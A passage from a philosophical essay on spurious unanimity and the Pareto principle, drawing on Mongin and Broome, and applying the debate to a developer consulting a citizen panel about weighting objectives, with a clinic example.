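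Mongin also thought that agreement could be spurious even when everyone accepts the same facts. In another version of his example, everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people more comfortable. One group wants only the first result and the other wants only the second, but both prefer the bridge to no bridge. Mongin denies that their agreement justifies building it. This is harder to accept, because neither group is mistaken and both get what they prefer. Citizens often support a budget for different reasons, and it would be strange to discard their agreement because of that. The weighted sum would normally be higher with the bridge, since both groups expect to gain.

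The opposing view is that people have a right to decide as well as an interest in good results. Mongin describes a democratic reading of the Pareto principle, on which laws are legitimate only if they come from the people, so whatever citizens decide unanimously should happen. He replies that a vote is a decision and may not reflect a preference, since people sometimes vote strategically. But he concedes that spurious unanimity probably creates some difficulty for democratic sovereignty, though not enough to call that sovereignty into question. If every member of a city council votes for a bridge, the council has authorized it, even if the members' predictions contradict one another.

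In *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome (1991) calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He thought one should either connect people's preferences with what should happen, as democracy does, or connect what is good for individuals with what is good overall.

Both sides of this distinction apply to the division proposal. Its formula estimates which reply would best serve people's aims, so using mistaken predictions would defeat its purpose. But much of the argument for consulting the public is that everyone has equal standing to decide, and a panel might reasonably resent a calculation that overruled its unanimous vote. The panel would have a stronger complaint if the developer had told it that its decision was final than if the developer had asked only for objectives and weights.

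A developer can avoid much of this conflict by showing the panel the experts' estimate and holding another vote. If the two citizens at the clinic accept that more visits and fewer visits are equally likely, both will withdraw their support. If they don't accept it, they may know something about the clinic's patients that the experts missed, or they may distrust the experts without good reason. The clinic could run a randomized trial to find out. If a trial isn't possible, the panel and the developer need to have agreed beforehand whose answer prevails.
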